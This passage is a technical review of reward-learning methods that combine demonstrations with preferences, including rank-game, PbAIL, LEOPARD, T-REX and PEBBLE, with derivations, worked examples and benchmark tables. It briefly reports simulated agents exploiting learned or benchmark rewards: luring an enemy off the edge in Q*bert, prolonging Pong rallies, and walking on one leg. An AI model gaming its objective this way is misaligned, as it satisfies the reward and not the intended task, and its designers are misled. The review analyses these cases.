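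L_k also does not guarantee that the reward satisfies the rankings. With one pair the order is always correct, but adding a third behaviour can make it wrong. Suppose the expert picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, the agent picks each half the time, and a stored behaviour ranked between them picks A 20% of the time, B 70% and a third action, C, 10%. With targets of 10 for the expert, 0 for the agent and 5 for the stored behaviour, the ideal rewards are 6.0 for A, 3.9 for B and 5.0 for C. The stored behaviour then averages 4.45, below the agent's 4.96, although the dataset ranks it higher. Rewards of 2.5 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C would have satisfied both rankings.

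This happens because L_k pulls the reward of every step towards the target, but a ranking depends only on the average. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and measured it on randomly generated behaviours. The loss preserved almost all of the rankings when there were many states, but it did worse as the number of rankings grew.

### How much does the theorem guarantee?

Sikchi and colleagues proved a limit on how far the agent can fall behind the expert at equilibrium in the game with only the expert's ranking. The theorem allows for two errors. The policy error ε_π is how far the agent's return under the learned reward falls short of the best possible return. The ranking error ε_r reflects how far the loss on a finite sample can differ from the true loss.

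The proof has three steps.

1. If the ranking error is small, the learned reward is close to the ideal k · D.
2. The agent is nearly optimal for that reward, so the expert cannot score much higher. Under the ideal reward, the expert's lead is k times a divergence between the two occupancy measures (0.099k in the two-action example), so the divergence must be small.
3. Policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar returns under any bounded reward, including the expert's unknown one.

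The result is

|expert's return − agent's return| ≤ (4R_E / (1 − γ)) · √( ((1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√ε_r) / k )

where R_E is the largest true reward and R_max the largest learned one.

The bound is loose. If the discount factor is 0.99, k and both maximum rewards are 1, the policy error is 0.1, and the ranking error is one in a million, then the expression under the root is 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005 and the bound is about 28. The highest possible return is 100, so even with almost perfect data, the agent could lose more than a quarter of it and still satisfy the bound.

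Some of this slack comes from the proof. It measures the distance between the occupancy measures on a scale from 0 to 2 in one line and on a scale from 0 to 1 in the next, which doubles the bound. It also ignores the assumption that true rewards are never negative, which doubles it again. Correcting both brings the figure down to about 7. (The version in the paper's appendix has √(2ε_r) in place of √ε_r, which gives about 33, but that is because a derivative is missing a factor of two.)

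The assumed ranking error is a bigger problem. Sikchi and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one of the tools for estimating it, but by that inequality, reaching an error of one in a million with 95% confidence requires about two trillion independent samples from both the expert and the agent, even for a single fixed reward function. One demonstration of 1,000 steps gives an error nearer 0.05. The printed bound is then about 370, more than three times the highest possible return. The theorem therefore confirms that the game has the right goal, but only experiments can show that it works with one demonstration.

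### Rankings made by blending trajectories

Sikchi and colleagues generate extra rankings, without asking people for more preferences, by blending an agent trajectory with an expert trajectory step by step. In a blend that is one third expert, each state is one third of the expert's state plus two thirds of the agent's. The absorbing states make all trajectories equally long, so the steps line up. Each blend receives a target between 0 and k, with higher targets for blends closer to the expert.

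The experiments used five blends. Evenly spaced targets worked, but the agent learned faster when the targets rose most steeply near its own behaviour. With k at 10, the schedule that the experimenters chose gives these values:

| Share of expert in the blend | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced target | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Target used | 0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 10 |

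These rankings contain no new information about the task. They smooth the reward, so that it changes gradually where it might otherwise stay flat and then change abruptly. The idea comes from mixup, a technique that trains image classifiers on blends of two images. Blending whole trajectories worked better than blending randomly chosen states or using either of two standard methods for smoothing a network.

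The rankings are certain to be correct only if the true reward is linear in the state variables, which it often isn't. For example, halfway between a gripper above the handle and a gripper below it is a gripper at the handle, which could be better than either. Some blends may also be physically impossible. For that reason, Brown and colleagues avoid this kind of augmentation and compare only trajectories that the agent or a demonstrator has produced.

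### Rankings of stored attempts

Offline preferences do add information. The experiments supplied them as a ranking of ten trajectories, equivalent to 45 pairwise labels. The trajectories came from the stored experience of an agent trained on the true reward, and they were ranked by that same reward, as with a simulated teacher. The expert always ranks first.

The reward player minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One is for ranking the expert above the current agent, and the other, with a weight of 0.3, is for the stored trajectories. The method also cuts these trajectories into ten-step snippets and fits the total reward of each snippet, which reduces overfitting when there are so few trajectories.

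### Which player leads?

The policy and the reward depend on each other, so the order and size of their updates can determine whether training converges. Most adversarial methods alternate between small updates to each. Sikchi and colleagues instead model the two as players in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader's move accounts for the follower's best response to it. Either the policy or the reward can be the leader.

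- **Policy as leader (PAL).** The reward player trains almost to convergence on the agent's recent behaviour and discards older data. The policy then takes a limited number of steps before the reward player responds again.
- **Reward as leader (RAL).** The reward player trains on everything the agent has done so far, so each new batch changes the reward only slightly. The policy is supposed to adapt fully to each reward.

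Both algorithms are approximations. A true leader would calculate how its own update changes the follower's response, but the algorithms leave this out because it takes a lot of computation. The policy also doesn't adapt fully in RAL, because more policy updates require more practice in the environment, and too many updates slowed learning. In the final settings, both versions give the policy the same number of updates per round, typically 1,000. They differ mainly in the data used to train the reward, where PAL is close to GAIL and RAL is close to Discriminator-Actor-Critic.

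Two tests on Hopper show when the choice between PAL and RAL matters. In the first, Sikchi and colleagues replaced the demonstrations after 100,000 steps with ones of hopping backwards. PAL adapted faster, because RAL's stored rankings still reflected the old goal. In the second, they made the robot 20% heavier instead, and RAL adapted faster. They suggest that the added weight had not changed which states are good, and that RAL had a better overall estimate of this from its longer record of rankings.

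### One demonstration without actions

In the main experiments, each method learned from one expert trajectory containing only states. This is harder than ordinary imitation because the agent has to discover which actions lead to those states. It is also closer to what a robot could learn from video. Rank-game used blended trajectories but no preference labels in these tests, so the results measure how well it imitates, not how well it combines demonstrations with preferences.

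The table gives the return after two million steps, averaged over five runs, as a percentage of the expert's. The first two rows are versions of GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic that compare states only. OPOLO is an off-policy method that also learns to infer the missing actions. The "largest gap" rows use the paper's own code and settings, but with the older loss in place of L_k.

| Method | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
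|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, states only | 81 | 14 | 84 | 20 | 4 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic, states only | 95 | 85 | 55 | 86 | 19 |
| f-IRL | 97 | 96 | 101 | 71 | 78 |
| OPOLO | 90 | 89 | 79 | 93 | 25 |
| Largest gap, PAL | 86 | 91 | 76 | 82 | 94 |
| Largest gap, RAL | 92 | 97 | 94 | 78 | 91 |
| Rank-game, PAL | 87 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Rank-game, RAL | 99 | 101 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

On Humanoid, rank-game reached 97% of the expert's return, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic reached 19%. The 19% has a standard deviation of 32 points, which is consistent with one good run and four failures. The ranking loss explains little of the difference, because the same code with the older loss reached 94%. Most of the improvement on this task must come from what the two versions of the code share, such as the update order and the limits on the reward's range.

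L_k and the blended trajectories helped more on Ant, by 15 to 17 points. Averaged over the five tasks, they raised the score from 86% to 94% with PAL and from 91% to 96% with RAL. They also made learning faster. With the older loss, the code learned about as quickly as OPOLO, the fastest earlier method, while both versions of rank-game were clearly faster. Sikchi and colleagues think this is because fitting fixed targets is easier to optimise than maximising a gap. From their ablations, they attribute most of the gain to the loss, the reward range and the update frequency, and relatively little to the blended rankings.

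When the demonstrations also included actions, rank-game's advantage was smaller. It was among the fastest learners, but Sikchi and colleagues describe it only as competitive with the best existing methods.

### Pen and Door

Preferences mattered in two manipulation tasks, where the expert data again contained states but no actions. In Pen, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and in Door, a gripper has to open a door. An agent exploring either task rarely succeeds by chance. None of the earlier states-only methods learned either task, even with more expert data. Rank-game with blended trajectories also failed, and its agent kept dropping the pen.

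Only the variant with ten ranked trajectories came close to the expert. Rankings alone were not enough, since T-REX failed on both tasks with 10, 20 or 50 ranked trajectories. This is good evidence that the two kinds of data can be complementary, although the ten trajectories gave the agent more than an ordering. They came from the training history of another agent that eventually mastered the task, so they may include states on the way to success that the new agent would not have found alone. Sikchi and colleagues did not test the same ten trajectories without their ranking.

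Their noise test raises the same question. On Door, they randomly reversed a growing share of the snippet rankings, and the PAL version still learned to perform almost as well as the expert with 60% of them reversed. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that wrong rankings do little harm because the expert stays at the top regardless of the order below it. However, with more than half of the labels reversed, the ranking is on average worse than a coin toss, so an agent that still learns from it is probably not learning much from the order. It may be enough that the stored trajectories, in any order, have higher targets than the agent's own behaviour, which would draw the agent towards the states in them.

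The test covered only one task. Sikchi and colleagues still list noisy preferences as an open problem, since rank-game has no way to detect or discount them. They also report that its rewards could not be reused to train new agents.

### From fixed targets to likelihoods

Later methods kept the idea of ranking the agent's own behaviour but replaced the regression with a probability model. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) uses a logistic loss to rank stored data above the agent's. LEOPARD, by Brown and colleagues, extends the idea to several kinds of feedback at once. It ranks good demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour and failed demonstrations below it, and adds any known rankings among the demonstrations. It treats each preference label as a separate ordering of two items. The method works with any subset of these kinds of feedback,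 including preferences alone.

LEOPARD turns an ordering into a series of choices. For each trajectory, the model gives the probability of choosing it from a set that contains it and everything ranked below it:

P(choose τ) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + Σ exp R(τ′))

where the sum runs over the lower-ranked trajectories τ′. With only one of these, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If a demonstration has a predicted return of 3 and two of the agent's trajectories have returns of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the demonstration is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.67. Training raises this probability without setting a target for any return.

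This loss has a guarantee that L_k lacks. Brown and colleagues proved that if the total loss is below log 2, every pair is scored in its ranked order, because each choice must then have a probability above one half, and so the chosen trajectory must score higher than every alternative. The guarantee does not ensure that the assumed rankings are correct, and they can be wrong. In Cliff Walking, a small grid task, the agent's early attempts were often as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues had to stop ranking the agent above them.

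Brown and colleagues also tested whether combining more kinds of feedback improves results, keeping the total amount roughly constant. No mixture was best on every task. Good demonstrations alone did best on Ant and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, while demonstrations with preferences did best on Half Cheetah and a mixture of all types did best on Cliff Walking. Demonstrations with preferences performed consistently well, though the results were noisy. The researchers did not compare LEOPARD with rank-game, so it is unclear whether likelihoods or fixed targets work better in practice.

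## What do artificial comparisons between agent and data add to human labels?

Annotators in the standard preference pipeline spend much of their time waiting for the agent to produce new behaviour. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, asked for preferences over existing recordings instead, so reward learning needed no new behaviour. But the reward network then learns only about the behaviour in those recordings. In Pusher, a MuJoCo task, a robot arm has to push a white cylinder to a red spot. The recordings show the arm working on the cylinder, but a new agent starts by moving the arm around far from the cylinder, where the labels give little guidance about which movements are better.

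Preference-based adversarial imitation learning (PbAIL) uses virtual preferences, which are comparisons that rank a stored step above one of the agent's steps by assumption, without asking an annotator. Zhang and colleagues at Kyoto University (not the group behind CAIL) designed PbAIL for an agent that has stored trajectories, preference labels on clips from them and an environment to practise in. The trajectories can be poor, and nobody labels the agent's own behaviour.

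### From comparing policies to comparing steps

PbAIL starts by applying the Bradley-Terry model to whole policies. Let b be the policy that produced the stored data, π the agent's policy, and v_b and v_π their expected returns under a learned reward r. The probability that b is preferable to π is then σ(v_b − v_π), where σ is the logistic function, and the objective is

max over r, min over π:  log σ(v_b − v_π)

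The reward player widens the gap between the two returns, and the agent narrows it. Taken literally, this is the "largest gap" game that Sikchi and colleagues wanted to avoid, and here nothing limits the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also note that estimates of whole returns are noisy. They therefore train the reward on pairs of single steps, where x is a state-action pair from the stored data and x′ is one from the agent:

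L_virtual = −E[ log σ(r(x) − r(x′)) ]

By Jensen's inequality, reducing this loss raises a lower bound on the original objective. Zhang and colleagues present the change as a way to make optimisation efficient, but it also changes the result, because the original objective has no finite solution, while the pairwise loss has one wherever the data and the agent overlap.

PbAIL adds this loss to the Bradley-Terry loss on the real labels and trains one reward network on the sum. SAC trains the agent on that reward, and PbAIL takes the agent's steps for the next comparisons from SAC's replay buffer.

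### Why this is GAIL in another form

The solution to the pairwise loss turns out to be the log density ratio that a GAIL discriminator estimates. Let p(x) be the share of the stored data that consists of step x, and q(x) the share of the agent's data. Two steps x and y can meet in a comparison in two ways. Either x comes from the data and y from the agent, with probability p(x)q(y), or the reverse, with probability p(y)q(x). If d is the difference r(x) − r(y), these comparisons contribute

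−p(x)q(y) log σ(d) − p(y)q(x) log σ(−d)

This is a cross-entropy loss, so it is lowest when σ(d) equals the share of comparisons that x wins:

σ(d) = p(x)q(y) / (p(x)q(y) + p(y)q(x))

Converting this probability back to a reward difference gives

r(x) − r(y) = log(p(x) / q(x)) − log(p(y) / q(y))

The reward function r(x) = log(p(x) / q(x)) + c, for any constant c, satisfies this equation for every pair of steps. *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* (Uematsu and Lee) proves this for the general problem of ranking one class of objects above another. *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson) derives similar equivalences between ranking and classification from a broader theory.

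Gao and Zhou (2012) show in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that a pairwise hinge loss with a margin of 1 lacks this property. It would set the gap between any two steps of different quality to exactly 1. This is impossible with three steps of different quality, because the gap between the best and the worst would have to be 2.

In the two-action example, 80% of the actions in the stored data are A and 20% are B. The table shows the comparisons that pair A with B.

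| Agent's probability of A | A from data, B from agent | B from data, A from agent | Share that A wins | Ideal r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 80%, matching the data | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 31% | −0.81 |

GAIL's ideal discriminator gives the same gaps. When the agent picks each action half the time, the log ratios are 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, which also differ by 1.39. Like any discriminator, virtual preferences therefore give higher scores to actions that the agent takes less often than they appear in the data. Once the agent matches the data, only the real labels can still make one action score higher than another.

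Researchers had studied the same loss in image generation. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) trained a network to score real images above generated ones, and called it "relativistic" because it judges each image against another. In *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019) proved that the best achievable value of this objective measures the distance between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The paper also notes that the gap in scores tends to stop growing at around 2 or 3, because the loss is almost flat beyond that. This matters early in training, when the agent and the data may not overlap and the ideal gap is infinite.

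Unlike GAIL's loss, the pairwise loss leaves the constant c undetermined. On tasks where an attempt ends when the robot falls, c can create the same bias for or against survival that Kostrikov and colleagues found in GAIL and AIRL. The real labels don't determine c either, because they compare clips of equal length. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction such as absorbing states, so scores on these tasks may partly depend on the value c happens to take.

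### How virtual preferences hold the agent back

When the agent should surpass the data, the two losses pull in different directions. Suppose the stored data comes from a beginner who picks each action half the time, and the agent starts as a copy of the beginner. A teacher compares A with B directly and prefers A 65% of the time. If the two losses have equal weight, the ideal gap between the actions changes as the agent improves:

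| Agent's probability of A | Gap from real labels alone | Gap from virtual preferences alone | Gap from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, matching the data | 0.62 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.62 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.62 | −2.20 | −0.13 |

The agent would learn to pick A every time if it were trained on real labels alone. With both losses, it settles on picking A 80% of the time, because picking A more often would make B more rewarding. The virtual preferences shrink the gap from 0.62 to 0.41 even in the first row, where they favour neither action.

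A more decisive teacher, one who preferred A at least 75% of the time, would overcome this resistance and bring the agent to 100%. But PbAIL's real labels compare clips of up to 60 steps, so each label gives much less information about any particular step than the labels in this example do.

### An annotator that can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to stop treating virtual preferences as certain. They imagine a virtual annotator who first judges a pair by the true reward, then reports the judgement correctly with probability α and reverses it otherwise. The probability that this annotator ranks the stored step x above the agent's step x′ is

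P(x preferred to x′) = α · σ(r(x) − r(x′)) + (1 − α) · σ(r(x′) − r(x))

A second network estimates α for each pair from the reward difference and the position of the agent's trajectory in the stored experience. Position matters because later trajectories are more likely to be better than the data.

Suppose the agent has found a good step with a reward of 3, and the virtual preference ranks a stored step with a reward of 1 above it. The next table shows how α changes the effect of this comparison. "Push" is how strongly the loss raises the stored step relative to the agent's.

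| α | Probability of this virtual preference | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.32 | −0.09 |

Setting α = 1 gives the original virtual preference, which pushes the reward network strongly in the wrong direction. At 0.5, the comparison has no effect on the network. Below 0.5, the comparison counts as probably reversed, and training slightly widens the agent's lead.

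The model simplifies Deep Crowd-BT, which *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) introduced for preference labels from many unreliable people. Deep Crowd-BT's reliability network takes as input who gave each label, how others labelled the same pair and what the current reward predicts. Zhang and Kashima tested the method with 2,500 simulated annotators on four Atari games. On all four, agents learned faster with it than with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss or a majority vote, and on two they also performed better.

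Learning a reward together with the reliability of its labels creates an ambiguity. If every reward changes sign and every α becomes 1 − α, the formula gives the same probabilities, but an agent trained on the reversed reward would aim for the worst behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in a related model for several human experts. The method multiplies the reward difference by a trust value for each expert, which is positive for reliable experts, near zero for those who label at random and negative for those who are consistently wrong. In synthetic tests, it found the correct sign in about 99% of settings where most experts were reliable.

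PbAIL has only one virtual annotator, so it can't rely on a majority. It has two other safeguards. The real labels enter the loss without any α, so they penalize a reversed reward. Training also begins with 10,000 steps in which the reward network is trained as if all virtual preferences were correct, the reliability network learns to output values near 1, and the agent clones the stored data. The assumption is reasonable at that stage because the agent is usually worse than the data.

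After this phase, the reliability network can fit a virtual preference whichever way the reward ranks the pair, by moving α towards 1 if the ranking agrees with the preference and towards 0 if it doesn't. This flexibility may leave the virtual preferences with little influence on the reward.

### Seven tasks with beginner data

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC agents on the true reward of seven MuJoCo tasks. They recorded 50 trajectories per task from early versions of these agents that had reached 20% of their final performance. They took one clip from each trajectory, and a simulated teacher compared every pair of clips, producing 1,225 labels per task.

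The table gives average scores over five runs of a million steps each. A random policy scores 0, and an agent trained on the true reward for five million steps scores 1. "Labels only" fits a reward to the labels before the agent starts to train. "Labels and cloning" also trains the agent to copy the data, as Ibarz and colleagues did. CAIL uses the labels to weight the data. The last column shows SAC trained on the true reward.

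| Task | Stored data | Labels only | Labels and cloning | CAIL | PbAIL without reliability model | PbAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
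| Humanoid Standup | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.23 | −4.55 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

PbAIL scored highest among the methods without the true reward on five of the seven tasks, though its lead over CAIL on Half Cheetah was well within the variation between runs. Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for CAIL and 0.31 for the stored data. On three tasks it beat SAC with the true reward, which started without any data to copy. PbAIL clearly failed on Swimmer, where it scored less than half as much as the data it learned from.

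The version without the reliability model behaved much as the link to GAIL predicts. On six tasks it scored within 0.07 of the stored data, so it imitated the beginners and gained little from 1,225 labels. On Hopper it scored 0.31, compared with 1.13 for the full method. On Walker2d it scored at the level of a random policy, which neither the derivation nor the paper explains.

The Pusher results show most clearly what each component contributes. With labels alone, the agent ended up far worse than random, and cloning did not help. Adding virtual preferences raised its performance to the level of the data, and adding the reliability model then raised it above that level. But on Hopper and Walker2d, adding virtual preferences without the reliability model gave much lower scores than using labels alone.

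The ablation does not show how the reliability model works. The network may learn which virtual preferences are wrong, or it may simply weaken all of them once the agent has had a good start. A version that dropped the virtual preferences after the first 10,000 steps would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

Better data did not help PbAIL. When half of the trajectories came from agents at 50% of final performance, the average score of the data rose from 0.31 to 0.42, but PbAIL's average fell from 0.67 to 0.64. CAIL's scores rose on Ant, Walker2d and Hopper. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PbAIL suits tasks where preferences are easier to obtain than good trajectories. That advice depends on having plenty of labels, since CAIL had the higher average with 300 labels.

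### LEOPARD ranks whole trajectories

LEOPARD also assumes how the agent compares with stored data, but it compares whole trajectories. Brown and colleagues represent all feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some items uncompared. Each preference label has its own ordering, so contradictory labels can coexist.

The full likelihood multiplies together one choice for every trajectory i in every ordering j:

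P(feedback) = Πⱼ Πᵢ exp(βⱼR(τᵢ)) / (exp(βⱼR(τᵢ)) + Σ exp(βⱼR(τ′)))

The inner sum covers the trajectories τ′ that are ranked below τᵢ in ordering j. If there are none, the factor is 1. The coefficient βⱼ measures how reliably a source of feedback follows the reward.

In the earlier example, a good demonstration and two of the agent's attempts had predicted returns of 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the attempt with a return of 1 is replaced by a failed demonstration with the same return, and β is 1. The probability of choosing the good demonstration first is still 0.67, but there is now a second choice between the remaining two. The probability of choosing the agent's attempt over the failed demonstration is 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7) = 0.73.

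The likelihood is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the loss is −log 0.49, or 0.72. If the predicted returns of the good demonstration and the agent's attempt were swapped, the probabilities would be 0.24 and 0.88, and the loss would rise to 1.53. The loss of 0.72 is slightly above log 2 (0.69), even though all three trajectories are in the right order. A loss above log 2 therefore does not prove that the order is wrong, so Brown and colleagues' guarantee works in only one direction.

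With one good demonstration and one attempt by the agent, the formula becomes PbAIL's virtual preference loss applied to trajectories. By the same derivation, the demonstrations stop guiding the agent once its trajectories match them. LEOPARD has no counterpart to PbAIL's reliability network, so an agent that surpasses a good demonstration still ranks below it. This probably mattered little in the experiments, because the good demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

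### Why the order within the demonstrations matters

A simpler likelihood might only require that some demonstration be chosen ahead of the agent's behaviour. Brown and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose the network predicts a return of 5 for an excellent demonstration, 0 for a mediocre one, and 2 for the agent's current behaviour, which is actually worse than both. The probability of choosing either demonstration from the three is 149.4 / 156.8 = 0.95, so the loss is only 0.05 and training does little to correct the predictions.

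However, if the agent can only learn the excellent behaviour by passing through the mediocre one, it stays where it is, because the reward falls from 2 to 0 on the way. LEOPARD's likelihood includes a separate term for choosing the mediocre demonstration over the agent's behaviour, which has a probability of only 0.12. The total loss is 2.18, and training raises the reward of the mediocre demonstration above that of the agent's behaviour.

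The simpler likelihood also amplifies errors in the network's scores. It raises the reward of each demonstration in proportion to how highly the network already rates it, so a demonstration that happens to start with a high score gains more than the others. Brown and colleagues call their example "a little contrived", but it shows why adding a ranking of the demonstrations does not make up for a weak comparison with the agent.

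### Which mixtures of feedback worked best?

No mixture of feedback scored highest on every task in Brown and colleagues' tests. They ran each of five mixtures 16 times per task, and adding one kind of feedback meant using less of another. The simulated teacher was stochastic, so some of its preference labels were wrong. The table gives each average final reward followed by its standard error, so readers can judge how reliable each lead is.

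| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
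| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

On every task except Lunar Lander, adding preferences to good demonstrations changed the score by no more than the noise in the results. On Lunar Lander, good demonstrations alone had a clearer lead. The results are therefore stronger evidence for having good demonstrations than for adding preferences to them.

The Cliff Walking results are harder to interpret. The paper's text describes the mixture of all three kinds of data as the best, but in its table of final scores that mixture scores 514, while good and failed demonstrations score highest, at 883. Brown and colleagues also removed runs with extremely low rewards on this task: three of the 16 with good demonstrations alone, two with good demonstrations and preferences, and none with good and failed demonstrations. Including every run would probably increase the lead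 of good and failed demonstrations.

Preferences alone failed on this task. An agent loses one point per step for 250 steps unless it reaches the goal, so a score of −252 means it mostly avoided the cliff but never found the goal. On Half Cheetah, where any movement gives the teacher something to compare, preferences did about as well as good demonstrations.

Replacing some of the good demonstrations with failed ones considerably lowered the scores on Half Cheetah and Ant. These failures were unusual because Brown and colleagues produced them by training agents to minimise the true reward. An agent can learn what to avoid from a robot that runs backwards as fast as it can, but it learns little about how to run forwards. A person's failed attempt would often be closer to success, and the agent might learn more from it, though the attempt could also contain good steps that a low ranking would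 discourage.

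## What remains adversarial when there are no demonstrations?

The discriminator learns to tell demonstrations apart from the agent's own behaviour. If preference labels replace the demonstrations completely, only the agent's behaviour is left, and it is unclear what the agent competes against. Some preference-only methods have no adversary, while others keep part of the discriminator's loss or train the agent against a deliberately pessimistic reward.

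A method is adversarial if training its reward network lowers the score of whatever the agent currently does. GAIL's discriminator is trained this way, since its loss falls when the agent's state-action pairs score lower. A network trained only on preference labels is not adversarial in this sense, because each label raises the score of one clip and lowers the score of another, regardless of which policy produced them.

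### A reward fitted once

T-REX has no opponent. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019; not the Brown behind LEOPARD) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It starts from a few recordings ranked from worst to best, which need to show only states. The paper calls these recordings demonstrations, but the agent never tries to resemble them. The agent needs an environment to practise in, but nobody has to label its behaviour.

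1. **Fit a reward.** T-REX cuts short snippets from the recordings and labels each pair by the rank of the recordings they came from. Twelve Atari recordings contain only 66 ranked pairs, but they supplied 6,000 snippet pairs for most games. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor recording can contain a good stretch. The reward network trains on them with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. **Train the agent.** The reward is now fixed, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it.

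The table shows scores on eight Atari games. The T-REX and GAIL figures come from the best of three runs.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

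T-REX outscored the best recording on seven games. GAIL did badly, even though it was trained on ten recordings from the agent that produced the best one and, unlike T-REX, had access to the demonstrator's actions. In earlier tests, adversarial methods had failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations, so the gap is partly due to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

A fixed reward cannot be corrected when the agent reaches situations that the recordings do not cover. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all their labels at the start. In Q*bert, the agent found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge. No recording showed this trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, so the agent's very high score may be partly due to luck.

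The rankings do not have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid workers ranked the Atari recordings, their majority answers matched the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces a related method, D-REX, which needs demonstrations but no labels. D-REX clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the cloned policy and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. T-REX then learns from the resulting ranking. The noisy trajectories serve as negative examples, but they stay the same while the agent improves, so again the agent has no adversary.

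The D-REX paper also proves that such an agent will outperform its demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return exceeds the learner's own errors. Those errors include a term of 2ε / (1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, that term alone is 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor.

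### Labels that follow the agent

PEBBLE needs an environment and labels throughout training, but no demonstrations. The teacher compares clips of the agent's recent behavior, and so can correct a reward that the agent has learned to exploit. For example, an agent trained on the benchmark's reward for Walker got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, PEBBLE trained the agent to use both legs.

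Like a discriminator, this correction can take reward away from behaviour the agent has just discovered, but only if the teacher dislikes that behaviour. Both clips in each pair come from the agent, so a label that lowers the reward for one raises it for the other, and the labels don't penalise the agent's behaviour in general.

PEBBLE learned well without that pressure. It matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks, using 1,400 simulated labels, and on six Meta-World tasks. On the locomotion tasks, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method received at least as many labels but fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. With human labels, PEBBLE trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, all labeled by the researchers themselves, while the earlier work used 900.

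### AILP with an empty demonstration set

Taranovic and colleagues allow AILP's demonstration set to be empty, and describe the result as "a novel preference-learning method". Without demonstrations, only the agent's term of the demonstration loss can remain:

L_agent = −E_agent[log(1 − σ(φ(s, a)))]

This loss falls whenever φ falls, so minimizing it lowers the score of everything the agent does, good or bad. Its gradient with respect to φ is σ(φ), which is 0.5 when φ is 0 and 0.12 when φ is −2. The gradient shrinks as φ falls but never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite φ.

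The term lowers scores fastest for the actions the agent takes most often. Suppose the agent picks action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and gradient descent adjusts the two scores separately. Both scores fall, and the gap between them approaches log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, in B's favour. In general, φ approaches −log π(a | s) plus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. An agent trained on φ then receives more reward for actions it rarely takes.

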